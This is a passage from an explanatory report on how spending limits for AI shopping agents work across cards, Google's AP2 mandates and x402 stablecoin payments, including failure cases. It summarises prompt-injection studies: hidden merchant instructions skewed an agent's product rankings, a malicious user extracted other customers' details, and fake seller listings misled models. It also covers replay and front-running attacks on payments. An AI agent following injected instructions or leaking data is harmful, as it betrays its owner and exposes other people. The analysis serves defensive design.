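Even an accurate count covers only what the issuer has approved, and the final charge can be higher. In one of Stripe's examples, a supplier gets approval for $75 and later charges $92. The business has 110 days to dispute the extra $17. An agent could file the dispute automatically, which would help the owner recover the money but would not prevent the charge.

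An issuer may be unable to stop a payment it has already approved. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* states that charges for approved payments always succeed, even if the card is no longer active. Shops usually collect within a day, but hotels, airlines and car-rental companies can take up to 31 days. If an owner notices the loop after 399 purchases, freezing the card will block purchase 400 but not the $1,995 in payments already approved. To recover that money, the owner would have to persuade the sellers to cancel the orders or refund them.

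Some merchants skip approval and send a charge straight to clearing. Lithic warns that its spending limits can't block these "force posted" charges. Stripe allows recurring payments on expired cards, so an agent's subscriptions may continue after its card expires. The owner has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder to stop them.

Free trials cause the same problem with a delay. A subscription service may send a request for $0 to confirm that a card is valid, and Stripe approves such requests by default if they pass basic security checks. An agent that signs up for 200 free trials in an hour adds nothing to its spending total, so the budget doesn't slow the sign-ups. When the trials end, 200 services may try to charge the card, and the budget can then block most of the charges.

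### Bursts spread over many cards

Criminals already exploit spending limits that apply to a single card, as most do. In card testing, they try a tiny purchase or a $0 check on each of a long list of stolen or guessed card numbers to find the ones that work. A limit on each card would block almost none of these attempts, since no card is charged more than a few cents. Only someone who can see activity across many cards, such as the shop, its payment provider or the card network, can detect the attack.

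Payment companies have therefore built detection systems that check more than the total spent on one card. The Agentic Commerce Protocol requires every request for a payment token to include at least one fraud signal. Card testing is the only type defined so far, and the signal includes a score and one of three actions: allow the payment, block it or send it for manual review. Stripe gives sellers a similar score for its shared payment tokens, along with scores for stolen cards and for the likelihood that a bot is using the payment details. Sellers will need to interpret the bot score carefully, because legitimate customers' shopping agents are also bots.

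Payment companies can use these systems to spot a burst of payments that look harmless individually. If the 100,000 faulty agents all started buying the same forty-cent file, the tiny, identical payments might resemble card testing closely enough for a provider to block them. But the agents would be using real customers' cards, so software trained to find theft might approve most of the payments. To catch them reliably, a provider would have to look for unusual volume as well as fraud.

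Issuers could do this by limiting the total across all their agent cards, but their existing controls mostly work differently. Marqeta lets a card company apply a limit to one user, to everyone with a certain type of card, or to everyone in its programme. This appears to give each user the same separate limit, not one that they all share. Lithic's documentation gives an example of a programme-wide rule that allows each card $400 in cash withdrawals per day. If 100,000 agents' cards each had a $400 daily limit for purchases, they could spend a total of $40 million a day.

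Visa's Acquirer Monitoring Program also tracks fraud, disputes and suspected card testing across the shops each acquirer serves, and Visa can charge acquirers that exceed the programme's thresholds. This gives acquirers a reason to watch for problems that a card's own limit would miss. But the programme assesses them monthly, and the faulty agents could finish their purchases within hours. It would also count those purchases mainly if the owners disputed them or reported them as fraud. Any penalty would fall on the acquirer, which might pass it on to the shops, even though the buyers' agents were at fault.

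## Signed spending mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, puts an agent's spending limit in a mandate that the owner signs and the agent carries, so that any participating shop or payment company can check it. A limit on an agent's card works only inside the systems of the companies behind that card. Google announced the protocol in September 2025. It supports cards first, and Google plans to add other payment systems, including UPI and Pix. One of the sample programs pays by x402, a method of sending stablecoins over the web.

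According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets agents complete purchases while their owners are away, such as buying tickets as soon as they go on sale. Google released this version in April 2026, when it handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys, and it was still the latest version in August. Its sample agents use mock payment companies, so AP2's documents show how its limits should work but don't show how they perform with real money.

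Two working groups at the FIDO Alliance (2026) are developing standards for agents. The Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa, is working on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a format Mastercard and Google developed for proving what a user approved. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people delegate actions to agents in general. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how people give consent and Verifiable Intent standardises how others check it.

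### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Job | Language model allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, assembles the order and buys it | Yes, expected |
| Trusted surface | Shows the owner the terms and obtains a signature | No |
| Credential provider | Checks the agent's authority to pay and supplies the payment details | Yes |
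| Merchant | Checks that the agent may buy these goods and fulfils the order | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment details belong to this order and takes the payment | Yes |

A phone's wallet app could be both the trusted surface and the credential provider. One company may play all five roles. For a card payment, the credential provider may pass the mandate to the card network and get a network payment token in return.

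A merchant can use a language model to talk to customers' agents, but it has to check mandates with deterministic code, which applies fixed rules. The same applies to the other roles. A persuasive message to the merchant's chatbot should therefore not affect whether a $240 order passes a $200 limit.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2 has two types of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which account, and the credential provider, the card network and the processor check it. The merchant signs each order, and both mandates contain a hash of it (a short code computed from the order's contents). If anyone changes the order afterwards, its hash no longer matches the one in the mandates.

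An owner who is present sees the finished order and signs both mandates as closed mandates, which apply only to that purchase. An owner who wants the agent to buy on its own signs open mandates instead, which contain conditions. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than $1,000.

The agent drafts the open mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the owner, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use it. When the agent later finds suitable tickets, it signs closed mandates for that order. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which compares the purchase with the owner's conditions before releasing a payment token. The merchant makes the same comparison using the checkout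 mandates. The merchant and the processor then return signed receipts.

Since the agent drafts the mandate that will restrict it, an agent that has gone wrong can ask for too much. If it proposes a budget of $10,000 instead of $1,000, the owner has to notice the extra zero. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ryan Galluzzo of the American standards agency NIST has warned about "consent exhaustion". Open mandates lower this risk because they need fewer approvals, but each approval then matters more.

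### What the owner can limit

The main limits in an open payment mandate are these:

| Limit | What it restricts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | Each payment | The amount must lie between a minimum and a maximum, in a stated currency |
| Budget | All payments under the mandate | This payment plus earlier ones must not exceed the maximum |
| Recurrence | Repeated use of the mandate | On demand or at set intervals, from daily to annual, with an optional maximum number |
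| Payees | Who receives the money | The payee must be on the owner's list |
| Expiry | The life of the mandate | The mandate stops working at a set time |

An owner can also restrict which card or account the agent uses and when the payment takes place. In the checkout mandate, the owner can list acceptable merchants and goods.

AP2 requires a company checking a mandate to treat the check as failed if it doesn't recognise one of the mandate's conditions. That is safer than Stripe's practice of approving card payments it has no reason to decline. But AP2 doesn't require owners to set a budget, a ceiling or an expiry time. It only recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour.

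The shortest wait that the recurrence limit can require between payments is one day. An owner can also let the agent pay on demand, which presumably means without any wait. Under an on-demand mandate with a $1,000 budget, the agent that buys a forty-cent file once a second could make 2,500 purchases in about 42 minutes. A maximum of 20 payments would stop it after 20 seconds and $8. That maximum never resets, so the agent would stay stopped, as it would under the European counters. But an owner whose agent had a good reason to buy a 21st file would have to sign again.

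Developers can add their own conditions to AP2, such as an hourly limit. Companies that don't recognise a new condition would have to reject the mandate, so the condition would be of little use until most companies had adopted it.

### A $1,000 budget, purchase by purchase

Suppose an owner wants an agent to equip a home office during June. The owner signs an open payment mandate with a $1,000 budget, a $200 limit per payment, three approved shops and an expiry at the end of the month. The agent may pay on demand, up to ten times.

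| Date | Attempted purchase | Deciding check | Result | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Printer, $180 | Passes every check | Approve | $180 |
| 5 June | Monitor, $240 | Above the $200 ceiling | Decline | $180 |
| 6 June | Smaller monitor, $199 | Passes every check | Approve | $379 |
| 9 June | Keyboard, $60, from a fourth shop | Payee not on the list | Decline | $379 |
| 12 June | Desk, $200 | Exactly at the ceiling | Approve | $579 |
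| 15 June | Scanner, $195 | Passes every check | Approve | $774 |
| 19 June | Shelves, $190 | Passes every check | Approve | $964 |
| 23 June | Headset, $50 | Total would be $1,014 | Decline | $964 |
| 24 June | Cheaper headset, $36 | Total is exactly $1,000 | Approve | $1,000 |
| 1 July | Cable, $5 | Mandate has expired | Decline | $1,000 |

The agent makes six of the ten payments allowed. It is unclear whether declined attempts also count under AP2, because the recurrence rule refers to earlier "presentations" of the mandate. If they do, the agent has used nine of its ten attempts by 24 June. Counting them would help stop a loop of repeated failed payments. European providers, by contrast, need to count only successful payments.

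These checks would let the agent buy the same printer five times. Five printers cost $900, and each purchase is below the ceiling and from an approved shop, so the budget would block only the sixth. The owner could list the acceptable goods in the checkout mandate and allow one item per order, but AP2 applies that quantity to each order separately, so five one-printer orders would still pass. AP2 can't yet spread one shopping list over several orders. According to its documentation, anyone who adds this feature will have to consider how to prevent duplicates.

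### Who keeps the running total

To enforce the budget, someone has to know that the agent has already spent $964 when it tries to buy the $50 headset. AP2 states that checking a budget "requires tracking the total amount spent using this Payment Mandate", but doesn't specify who should do this. The credential provider is the obvious candidate because it must check every condition in the payment mandate before releasing the payment details, and it receives a receipt afterwards. A participating card network must also check these conditions. The agent keeps its receipts too, and is supposed to deduct each purchase from its remaining budget. Merchants can't track the total because they can count only their own sales.

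If one credential provider handles all six payments, it can keep an accurate total. But a mandate can allow several payment instruments, and AP2's example lists a card and a UPI account. If two providers supply them and each counts only its own payments, the agent can spend $1,000 through each. A merchant can also act as the credential provider for cards it has on file. If three approved shops do this and each counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $3,000 on a $1,000 budget. AP2's rule calls for a total across the whole mandate, but AP2 doesn't specify how providers should share that total. Selective disclosure, which limits each company to the parts of a mandate it needs, makes sharing harder.

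EMVCo, the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, raises the same problem in its draft framework for agent payments, which is open for comment until 30 September 2026. It says that cumulative budgets may require a record that several companies can consult over time. It proposes "Intent Services", through which those companies could register a customer's permission, look it up and keep it current.

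If all the providers in the example used one such service, they could see that $964 had already been spent and refuse the headset purchase. The service would also be a new choke point, because whoever ran it could see agents' permissions across many banks and shops. But EMVCo's framework covers only cards, so an agent could still use up its budget by card and then keep spending from a stablecoin wallet.

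Under AP2, the provider adds each approved amount to the total, but there is no rule for subtracting refunds. If the owner returns the $180 printer, a provider that follows the rule literally will still count it. That would frustrate the owner, but it would also stop the agent that kept buying and returning a laptop.

### Signing several purchases at once

Even a single provider can approve more than the spending cap if payments arrive together. Suppose the agent signs closed mandates for ten orders of $190 each before it has spent anything. If the provider checks every order while the recorded total is still zero, all ten pass and the agent spends $1,900. If the provider instead checks the orders one at a time and adds each approved amount to the total before checking the next, only five pass, for $950. AP2 requires the provider to add the amount after approval, but not to finish one payment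 before checking the next.

AP2 treats it as a form of double spending when an agent uses one open mandate to approve several conflicting purchases. The agent must not sign overlapping closed mandates unless it has receipts showing that the earlier ones failed. Credential providers, networks and processors are allowed to reject overlapping mandates or cancel payment tokens they have already issued, but they don't have to.

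Read literally, the rule binds the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which is the language model, the part most likely to break it. This is probably a drafting error. AP2 also requires the agent's software to protect the receipts from the language model, and it suggests putting the private key behind deterministic code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. An agent built this way would be unable to sign ten overlapping purchases even if its language model requested them.

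AP2 also bars the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This rule would forbid the second purchase in the home-office example, since the first one succeeded. The recurrence limit presumably creates an exception, though the rule doesn't mention one.

The gap matters most for mandates meant for a single purchase. AP2's sample mandate lets an agent buy one pair of $199 trainers from one shop within an hour, with a $200 price ceiling but no budget and no limit on recurrence. A hijacked agent could open ten checkouts at that shop and sign for ten pairs, for a total of $1,990. Each order would contain the right shoes at an acceptable price. Unless the credential provider or someone else rejected the duplicates, the only barrier would be the agent's own code. An owner could guard against this by adding a $200 budget and a maximum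 of one payment. The provider would then have to check both limits.

Relying on the agent's code is reasonable when a reputable company wrote it and the danger comes from the language model's mistakes. The code offers little protection if the developer is dishonest or the owner has altered the software. In those cases, the other companies would have to detect the overlap.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes keeping the count outside the agent. All of an agent's requests to other software would pass through a proxy, a server that checks them against a signed mandate and blocks those that break it. The other software would accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent couldn't go around it. The proxy could limit both total payments and the number of requests of any kind, so it could slow free downloads as well as purchases. Racioppi is still building the system and has a plan for measuring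 its performance but no results yet. An owner would also have to choose to use it.

### Cents or dollars

AP2's documentation is inconsistent about how to write amounts of money. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but the example maximum is 100.50. It doesn't specify a unit for the budget field, and the example there is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. The sample mandate writes its $200 ceiling as 20000.

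These differences could multiply or divide a limit by a hundred:

| Limit the owner wants | Written as | Correct reading | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 ceiling | 20000 | $200, if read as cents | $20,000, if read as dollars |
| $1,000 budget | 100000 | $1,000, if read as cents | $100,000, if read as dollars |
| $1,000 budget | 1000.00 | $1,000, if read as dollars | $10, if read as cents |

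A budget of $10 would block the $180 printer, and the owner would soon notice. A budget of $100,000 would cause no trouble during normal use, so it might go unnoticed until the agent got stuck buying the printer repeatedly. The agent would then buy ten printers instead of five, because only the maximum of ten payments would stop it. Without that maximum, it could buy 555 printers for $99,900.

This could happen without either company making an obvious mistake. An agent's developer might write the budget in cents, as in most of AP2, while the credential provider follows the budget example and reads it in dollars. The trusted surface could then show the owner "$1,000" while the provider enforced $100,000. The signature would still be valid, because it proves only that nobody has changed the number. The FIDO Alliance, which certifies products that work with its standards, could test for this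 mismatch before AP2 comes into wide use.

### Assuming that the agent will be fooled

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a product description, and the agent's language model may follow them. AP2 assumes that developers cannot prevent this with current technology and treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its mandates are meant to limit what a compromised agent can do.

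Signed mandates should work well against outright theft. A hijacked agent with the home-office mandate can't send money to an unlisted shop, pay $5,000 for a desk or change an order after the merchant has signed it. Someone who steals the open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. If the provider keeps an accurate total, the owner can lose at most $1,000, whereas an agent with an ordinary card number could spend up to the card's limit. A merchant unsure whether an order meets the owner's wishes can also ask the owner to confirm it.

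The agent can still choose badly within those limits. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping system based on AP2 to see how easily they could influence such choices. They used four agents, all running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and asked for outdoor basketball shoes in every trial. They don't say which version of AP2 they used, but it had the intent, cart and payment mandates that preceded version 0.2. They tested purchases with the user present, not the autonomous purchases that version 0.2 introduced.

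The first attack imitated a dishonest merchant hiding instructions in a product description. Without the instructions, the agent did not favour an irrelevant product in any of ten trials. With them, it ranked the merchant's product first in all ten, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as for a particular brand. The mandates remained cryptographically valid because the attack changed the agent's recommendation before anyone signed them.

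In the second attack, a malicious user tried to persuade the system to reveal other customers' stored details. The system revealed them in two of ten trials and partially attempted to in three more. This was a failure to protect data rather than to limit spending. Version 0.2 requires participants to do their checks in deterministic code, which could prevent such leaks if developers also check requests for customers' details this way.

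These are small samples from one model. If the first attack worked only 70% of the time, it would still succeed ten times in a row in about 3% of such experiments. Debi and colleagues also measured only which product came first, not what people bought. A user who saw the wrong brand in the cart could refuse to sign. Under an open mandate nobody looks at the cart, so the owner's protection depends largely on how precisely they have described the goods. A dishonest merchant can't substitute another shoe if the owner has named a particular one, but if the owner has set only a price and a list of shops, the merchant can sell the agent anything that meets those limits.

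The signed record may then weaken the owner's case in a dispute, because the mandates and receipts that AP2 keeps as evidence would show that the owner approved the conditions and the agent met them. AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss.

### Delegation and multiple mandates

AP2 doesn't yet cover agents that pass their authority to other agents. Suppose a travel-booking agent with a $1,000 mandate wants separate agents to book the flight, the hotel and the car. Under version 0.2, the travel-booking agent has no standard way to give each of them part of the budget, so the owner might have to sign three more mandates.

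Racioppi's design lets an agent delegate authority, but never more than it has. This rule alone wouldn't protect a budget. If the travel agent gave each of the three agents a $1,000 limit, none would have more authority than the travel agent, but together they could spend $3,000 unless all their payments also counted towards the original limit. Racioppi lists the relationship between quotas and delegation as an open question.

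An AP2 budget also applies to only one mandate. An owner who signs five $1,000 mandates for different tasks has authorised $5,000, and AP2 has no overall limit across mandates. It recommends that the shopping agent let owners manage their active mandates, and it emphasises short lifetimes and notifications. However, it doesn't define how to cancel a signed mandate with the credential provider. An owner who discovers that an unauthorised party has a mandate may have to block the card or wait for the mandate to expire.

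### Stopping every copy of a faulty agent

AP2 is designed to restrict agents without having to trust them, and it leaves the surrounding shopping systems to identify them. Visa's scheme, by contrast, registers the companies behind agents and could refuse all requests from a registered company. EMVCo is considering ways to identify agents and mark their transactions, which it may cover in future publications.

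Whether anyone could stop a faulty agent across all its users depends on how others verify the owner's approval. In one of AP2's two methods, the company that provides the agent collects the owner's approval and signs the mandate. Credential providers and merchants keep lists of agent companies whose signatures they accept. If a company sent out a bad update, they could remove that company from their lists and refuse payments from all its agents. Each would have to decide separately, and removal would also block the company's agents that still worked properly.

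In the other method, the owner signs with a digital credential from a bank or another trusted issuer. The owner can then use many agents without each shop having to trust the companies behind them. A shop can also accept a mandate without knowing which company's software is using it, so removing that company from a list would have no effect.

Suppose 100,000 owners have each signed the home-office mandate, and then a bad update makes their agents buy printers repeatedly. The budget stops each agent after five printers, but together the agents have already placed 500,000 orders worth $90 million, and every payment has passed AP2's checks.

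## Stablecoin payments over HTTP 402

When an agent pays by card or under an AP2 mandate, a company can refuse the payment if the agent has reached its limit. When an agent pays in stablecoins from its own wallet, there may be no company that can do this. The most widely used system for these payments is x402, which the American crypto exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. AP2 can use x402 to make a payment, but x402 also works without AP2's mandates.

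HTTP is the standard that browsers and websites use to exchange requests and replies. Each reply carries a code, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's engineers reserved code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. The code went largely unused because fixed card fees made payments of less than a dollar uneconomic.

### From request to delivery

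Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402 and states the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer one cent to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
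4. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks and settles the payment on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature, amount and recipient, and whether the wallet holds enough money.
5. The server prepares the forecast.
6. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
7. Once the payment is confirmed, the server sends the forecast.

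*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) notes that all this takes seconds and requires no account with the seller. The authorization covers one amount and one recipient, soon expires, and contains a number that the token's program on the blockchain will accept only once. A sample authorization from Wang and colleagues is worth a tenth of a cent and lasts 106 seconds.

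The facilitator's check resembles a card authorization, but it confirms the wallet's balance only at that moment and puts no hold on the money. The facilitator serves the seller and has no reason to know the owner's budget. If the signature is valid and the wallet holds enough money, the payment goes through, and nobody can reverse it after settlement.

In this arrangement, the wallet's balance is the last limit on spending. With $500 in its wallet, an agent that buys a one-cent file every second can make 50,000 purchases over nearly 14 hours. If the owner has set the wallet to refill automatically, the balance no longer limits spending.

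### The Machine Payments Protocol

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in mid-March 2026, with contributions from Visa. Like x402, it lets a server ask for payment during an ordinary web request. According to *Who Pays the Agent?*, which Harvey wrote for the crypto trading company Keyrock, x402 payments mostly use stablecoins, while MPP can handle cards, cryptocurrency and Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. Visa describes MPP as a two-party design, in contrast to x402's usual arrangement of buyer, seller and facilitator.

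The limits on an MPP payment depend on how the agent pays. MPP supports Stripe's shared payment tokens, which have a maximum amount and an expiry time. If a token draws on a card, the card's issuer can also decline the payment. If the agent pays the same seller in stablecoins from its own wallet, none of these limits applies.

Agents have a reason to choose stablecoins for small purchases because they cost less to process than card payments. Harvey puts the fixed fee for a card payment at about 30 cents and finds that 76% of x402 payments are smaller than that. He puts the cost of settling a stablecoin payment at $0.0001. Wang and colleagues measured a higher cost, about $202,000 for 119 million transactions, or $0.0017 each, which is still far below the card fee.

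### Limits the operator can remove

Without an issuer, the simplest place to put a spending limit is in the agent's own program or its wallet's settings, where the operator (the person or company running the agent) can remove it at any time.

A ceiling on each payment is especially useful with x402 because the seller's server sets the price. A dishonest seller could quote $500 for a forecast, and an agent that signed without checking would empty its wallet. A $1 limit per payment prevents this. Some wallets also require a person to approve every payment, but CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* notes that the approval can cost more than the payment is worth.

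A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the money and release it only under certain rules, such as a limit of $20 a day. The operator can still raise the limit if the contract lets its owner change the rules. Otherwise, neither the operator nor the agent can raise it, though the operator can put new money in a different wallet. Many agents already use smart-contract wallets. Harvey reports that AI agents make 37% of the transactions through one such wallet, Safe, on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, but this figure doesn't show how many of those wallets have spending limits.

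A hosting company can also hold the wallet's key and refuse to sign payments above a limit. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) has built x402 into Bedrock, its platform for AI models and agents. The customer can raise the limit if AWS lets them choose it, but otherwise has to accept the limit AWS sets or move the agent elsewhere.

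| Where the limit sits | Who can raise or remove it | How the operator can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's program or wallet settings | Operator, and perhaps the agent | Change the settings |
| Smart contract with adjustable rules | Operator | Change the rules |
| Smart contract with fixed rules | Nobody | Put new money in another wallet |
| Hosting company's own limit | Hosting company | Move to another host |
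| Facilitator's own limit | Facilitator | Buy from sellers that use another facilitator |
| Restriction in the stablecoin's contract | Stablecoin issuer | Pay in another token |

Harvey writes that Coinbase has deployed tens of thousands of agents with "built-in guardrails". Those guardrails could restrain an operator who wants the agent to run unchecked only if the operator can't switch them off. Even then, most of the workarounds in the last column take little effort.

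### How much of the traffic is real

Harvey counts 176 million x402 payments totaling $73 million, an average of about $0.41 each. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, says these payments were made between May 2025 and April 2026. The median payment was between $0.01 and $0.10, so a minority of much larger payments must have raised the average.

Many of these payments were not purchases in any ordinary sense. Some wallets paid themselves. Some sellers gave buyers the money to pay them, a form of wash trading, which makes a market look busier than it is. Visa and the data company Artemis tried to exclude such payments, along with tests:

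| Count | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402, Harvey's total to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | $0.41 |
| x402, Visa and Artemis, filtered, to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | $0.14 |
| MPP, Visa and Artemis, first few weeks | About 115,000 | About $25,000 | $0.22 |

If the first two counts cover the same traffic, the filter removed 38% of the payments but 79% of the money. Visa writes that the average payment on both systems is "a fraction of a cent", but this contradicts its own totals.

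The filter is hard to check because Artemis keeps its rules secret to stop projects from evading them. Its results also vary widely over time. According to Four Pillars, a crypto research company, it marked an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day. Forkast has cited Artemis for a share of about half, and also for the claim that more than 95% of the activity was machines testing the system. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 109.6 million payments left after Visa and Artemis removed the tests they had identified.

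Even the unfiltered totals differ. Ling and colleagues report about 130 million transactions by May 2026, fewer than Harvey counts up to April. They also report that monthly activity peaked in late 2025 and then fell. CryptoSlate reports a monthly figure of 2.89 million payments averaging $0.52, or about $50,000 a day. Forkast puts the real daily volume at $28,000 to $40,000. x402 therefore probably carries some real commerce, but not much yet.

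In a later count, Visa and Artemis found that about 4,000 wallets made some 90% of the spending left after filtering, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*. Limits on those wallets would cover most of today's real x402 spending. But anyone can create a new wallet in moments, so spenders who wanted to avoid the limits could switch wallets.

Wash trading also shows a weakness in using an agent's balance as its spending limit. If the seller sends each payment back, the balance never runs out. A budget that counts every outgoing payment would eventually stop the agent.

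### One payment, many deliveries

Three security studies in 2026 looked for ways to abuse x402. They covered different parts of the system:

| Study | What the researchers tested | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 facilitators that handled 99% of observed transactions | 49 violations of eight security rules, with at least one at every facilitator |
| Ling and colleagues | Coinbase's official software in four languages, a live AI service run by the company Thirdweb, and the listings of 24,875 paid resources | Five types of flaw |
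| Li and colleagues | Three software kits and four online services | Five practical attacks and 11 vulnerabilities |

Many of the flaws come from the delay between the facilitator's check and the settlement. The check doesn't reserve any money, so if an agent attaches the same authorization to several requests at once, each may pass before the blockchain records the first payment. The blockchain then accepts only one transfer, but the seller may already have delivered several times.

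Li and colleagues sent a service 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment. In the round with the most deliveries, the service delivered 248 times for one payment. They describe the four services they tested as "production" in one place and as testnet services in another, and the payments used test money. Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and a shop they had set up. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. The shop delivered twice for one payment in 6% of rounds, and never more than twice. The size of the problem evidently depends on the seller's software.

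These flaws weaken a spending limit even when it works as intended. In the round with 248 deliveries, an accurate budget would have recorded one payment of a tenth of a cent. The agent's owner would have had no reason to complain, but the seller would have done 248 times the work it was paid for.

A similar problem affects "upto" payments, in which the buyer signs a maximum and the seller charges the actual cost afterwards. This suits AI services because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. Ling and colleagues gave Thirdweb's service a maximum of one cent and sent it 50 requests at once. All 50 passed because the service checked only that a small minimum was still available. The service delivered answers worth 4.7 cents but collected a tenth of a cent, from four payments. The researchers attribute the 46 failed payments to the exhausted maximum. But one cent should have covered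 about ten average answers, so something else may have contributed.

In another test on the same service, a limit on the number of payments made matters worse by letting most requests go unpaid. Thirdweb's default settings allowed ten settlements a second but far more checks. When the researchers sent 50 requests in a second, the service answered all 50 and collected payment for five. This velocity check limited payments but not activity, and to slow the agent, the service would have had to refuse requests as soon as it could no longer collect payment.

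The price may also be a poor measure of how much work an agent causes. Some AI models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the seller has to pay for it. Ling and colleagues prove that a price based only on the visible answer can't be fair to ordinary buyers and also protect the seller from buyers who provoke long reasoning. Suppose that the same visible answer can cost the seller anything from *C*<sub>min</sub> to *C*<sub>max</sub>, and the price is *P*. An ordinary buyer pays *P*/*C*<sub>min</sub> times the cost, while a hostile buyer causes *C*<sub>max</sub>/*P* times as much cost as the price covers. Multiplying the two gives:

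(*P*/*C*<sub>min</sub>) × (*C*<sub>max</sub>/*P*) = *C*<sub>max</sub>/*C*<sub>min</sub>

Multiplying the ratio of price to lowest cost by the ratio of highest cost to price cancels out the price, so lowering one ratio always raises the other. If the cost ranges from 1 cent to 16 cents, a price of 4 cents charges an ordinary buyer four times the cost and lets a hostile buyer cause four times the cost that the price covers. An agent with a $1 budget could then use $4 worth of computing. Ling and colleagues estimate that hostile prompts could raise costs by 35 to 3,213 times, depending on the model, but they took the amounts of hidden reasoning from published research instead of measuring them.

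Sellers and facilitators can fix some of these problems. By February 2026, Coinbase and two other facilitators had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues reported and fixed some of them. The researchers recommend that sellers deliver only after settlement, or be able to undo the delivery if the payment fails. Waiting for settlement closes most of the gap for a fixed-price file, but adds a short delay. It is harder for a service that doesn't know the price until it has finished the work.

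### Failed payments and stolen ones

Wang and colleagues also examined transactions on Base and Solana, the two main blockchains for x402. On Base they found 1.86 million failed settlements, about 2% of the total. In 56% of the failures the authorization had already been used or cancelled, and in 39% the wallet didn't have enough money.

Fifty-seven senders accounted for more than a million of the failures involving used or cancelled authorizations, an average of about 18,000 each. The researchers consider this consistent with a few parties automatically reusing old payments, but it could also come from harmless retries or batch processing. The pattern closely resembles an agent caught in a loop. A spending limit wouldn't have counted any of these attempts, because no money left the wallet.

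Senders pay little or nothing in network fees for failed settlement attempts, because facilitators usually cover them. Failed settlements on both blockchains cost facilitators about $5,800 in total. A facilitator that charged for failed attempts, or blocked a sender after the first hundred, would be more likely to stop a loop of failed payments than any budget in the agent's wallet.

The greater danger for the agents' owners is paying and receiving nothing. Li and colleagues showed that someone who sees an authorization on its way to the seller can submit it to the blockchain first. The money still goes to the seller, but the seller's own attempt to collect it then fails, so the seller may refuse to deliver. In their live test, the buyer paid a hundredth of a cent in test money and got nothing. An agent that responded by signing a new payment could lose money repeatedly, up to whatever limit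 its wallet enforced.

An attacker can also mislead the agent before it pays anyone. Agents often find x402 sellers through online directories. Li and colleagues added one fake seller with a carefully written description to each of 12 categories in a simulated directory, then asked three language models to choose a seller. The models picked the fake about 70% of the time. When the researchers instead gave each category five fakes that looked more ordinary, the models picked one of them 60% of the time.

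These results measure what could go wrong, not how much money owners have lost. Wang and colleagues excluded attacks on wallets from their study, and Li and colleagues recorded the models' choices without letting them spend real money. The results suggest that a ceiling on each payment and a list of approved sellers would contain most of the damage from a fake seller, while a cumulative budget would contain repeated small losses.

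### APEX and budgets without a blockchain

A payment system can use HTTP code 402 without stablecoins. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for payments like those on India's UPI. The agent requests data, receives a 402 reply with a price, and pays through a separate payment service. The service gives the agent a signed token, which it exchanges for the data. The payments are simulated, and no bank takes part.

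The payment service refuses any payment that is above $10 or would take the day's total above $100. It checks both limits before settling the payment and records the total in the same database, so an agent can't get around the budget by changing its own program. Its operator could still use a different payment service.

Uddin and colleagues ran six scenarios, including normal use, overspending and attempts to reuse a token. The limits cut the agent's total spending across the six by 27%, from $550 to $400. The service blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token because it marks each token as used before releasing the data. Many of the x402 services in the security studies lacked this safeguard.

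The $150 saving is weaker evidence for the budget than it seems, because two-thirds of it may have come from blocking normal requests. The totals are consistent with a price of $5 per request and a single $100 budget for each scenario, enough for 20 requests. The budget would then have blocked 10 of the 30 requests in the overspending scenario and 20 of the 40 in the normal one. It limited spending as designed, but didn't distinguish excessive requests from normal ones.

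APEX also ran on one computer with one database, which made keeping an accurate total fairly easy. A national payment system would have to keep one across many banks and servers while handling simultaneous payments. APEX's main lesson for x402 is that the party keeping the total should also be able to refuse the payment.

### Escaping card controls

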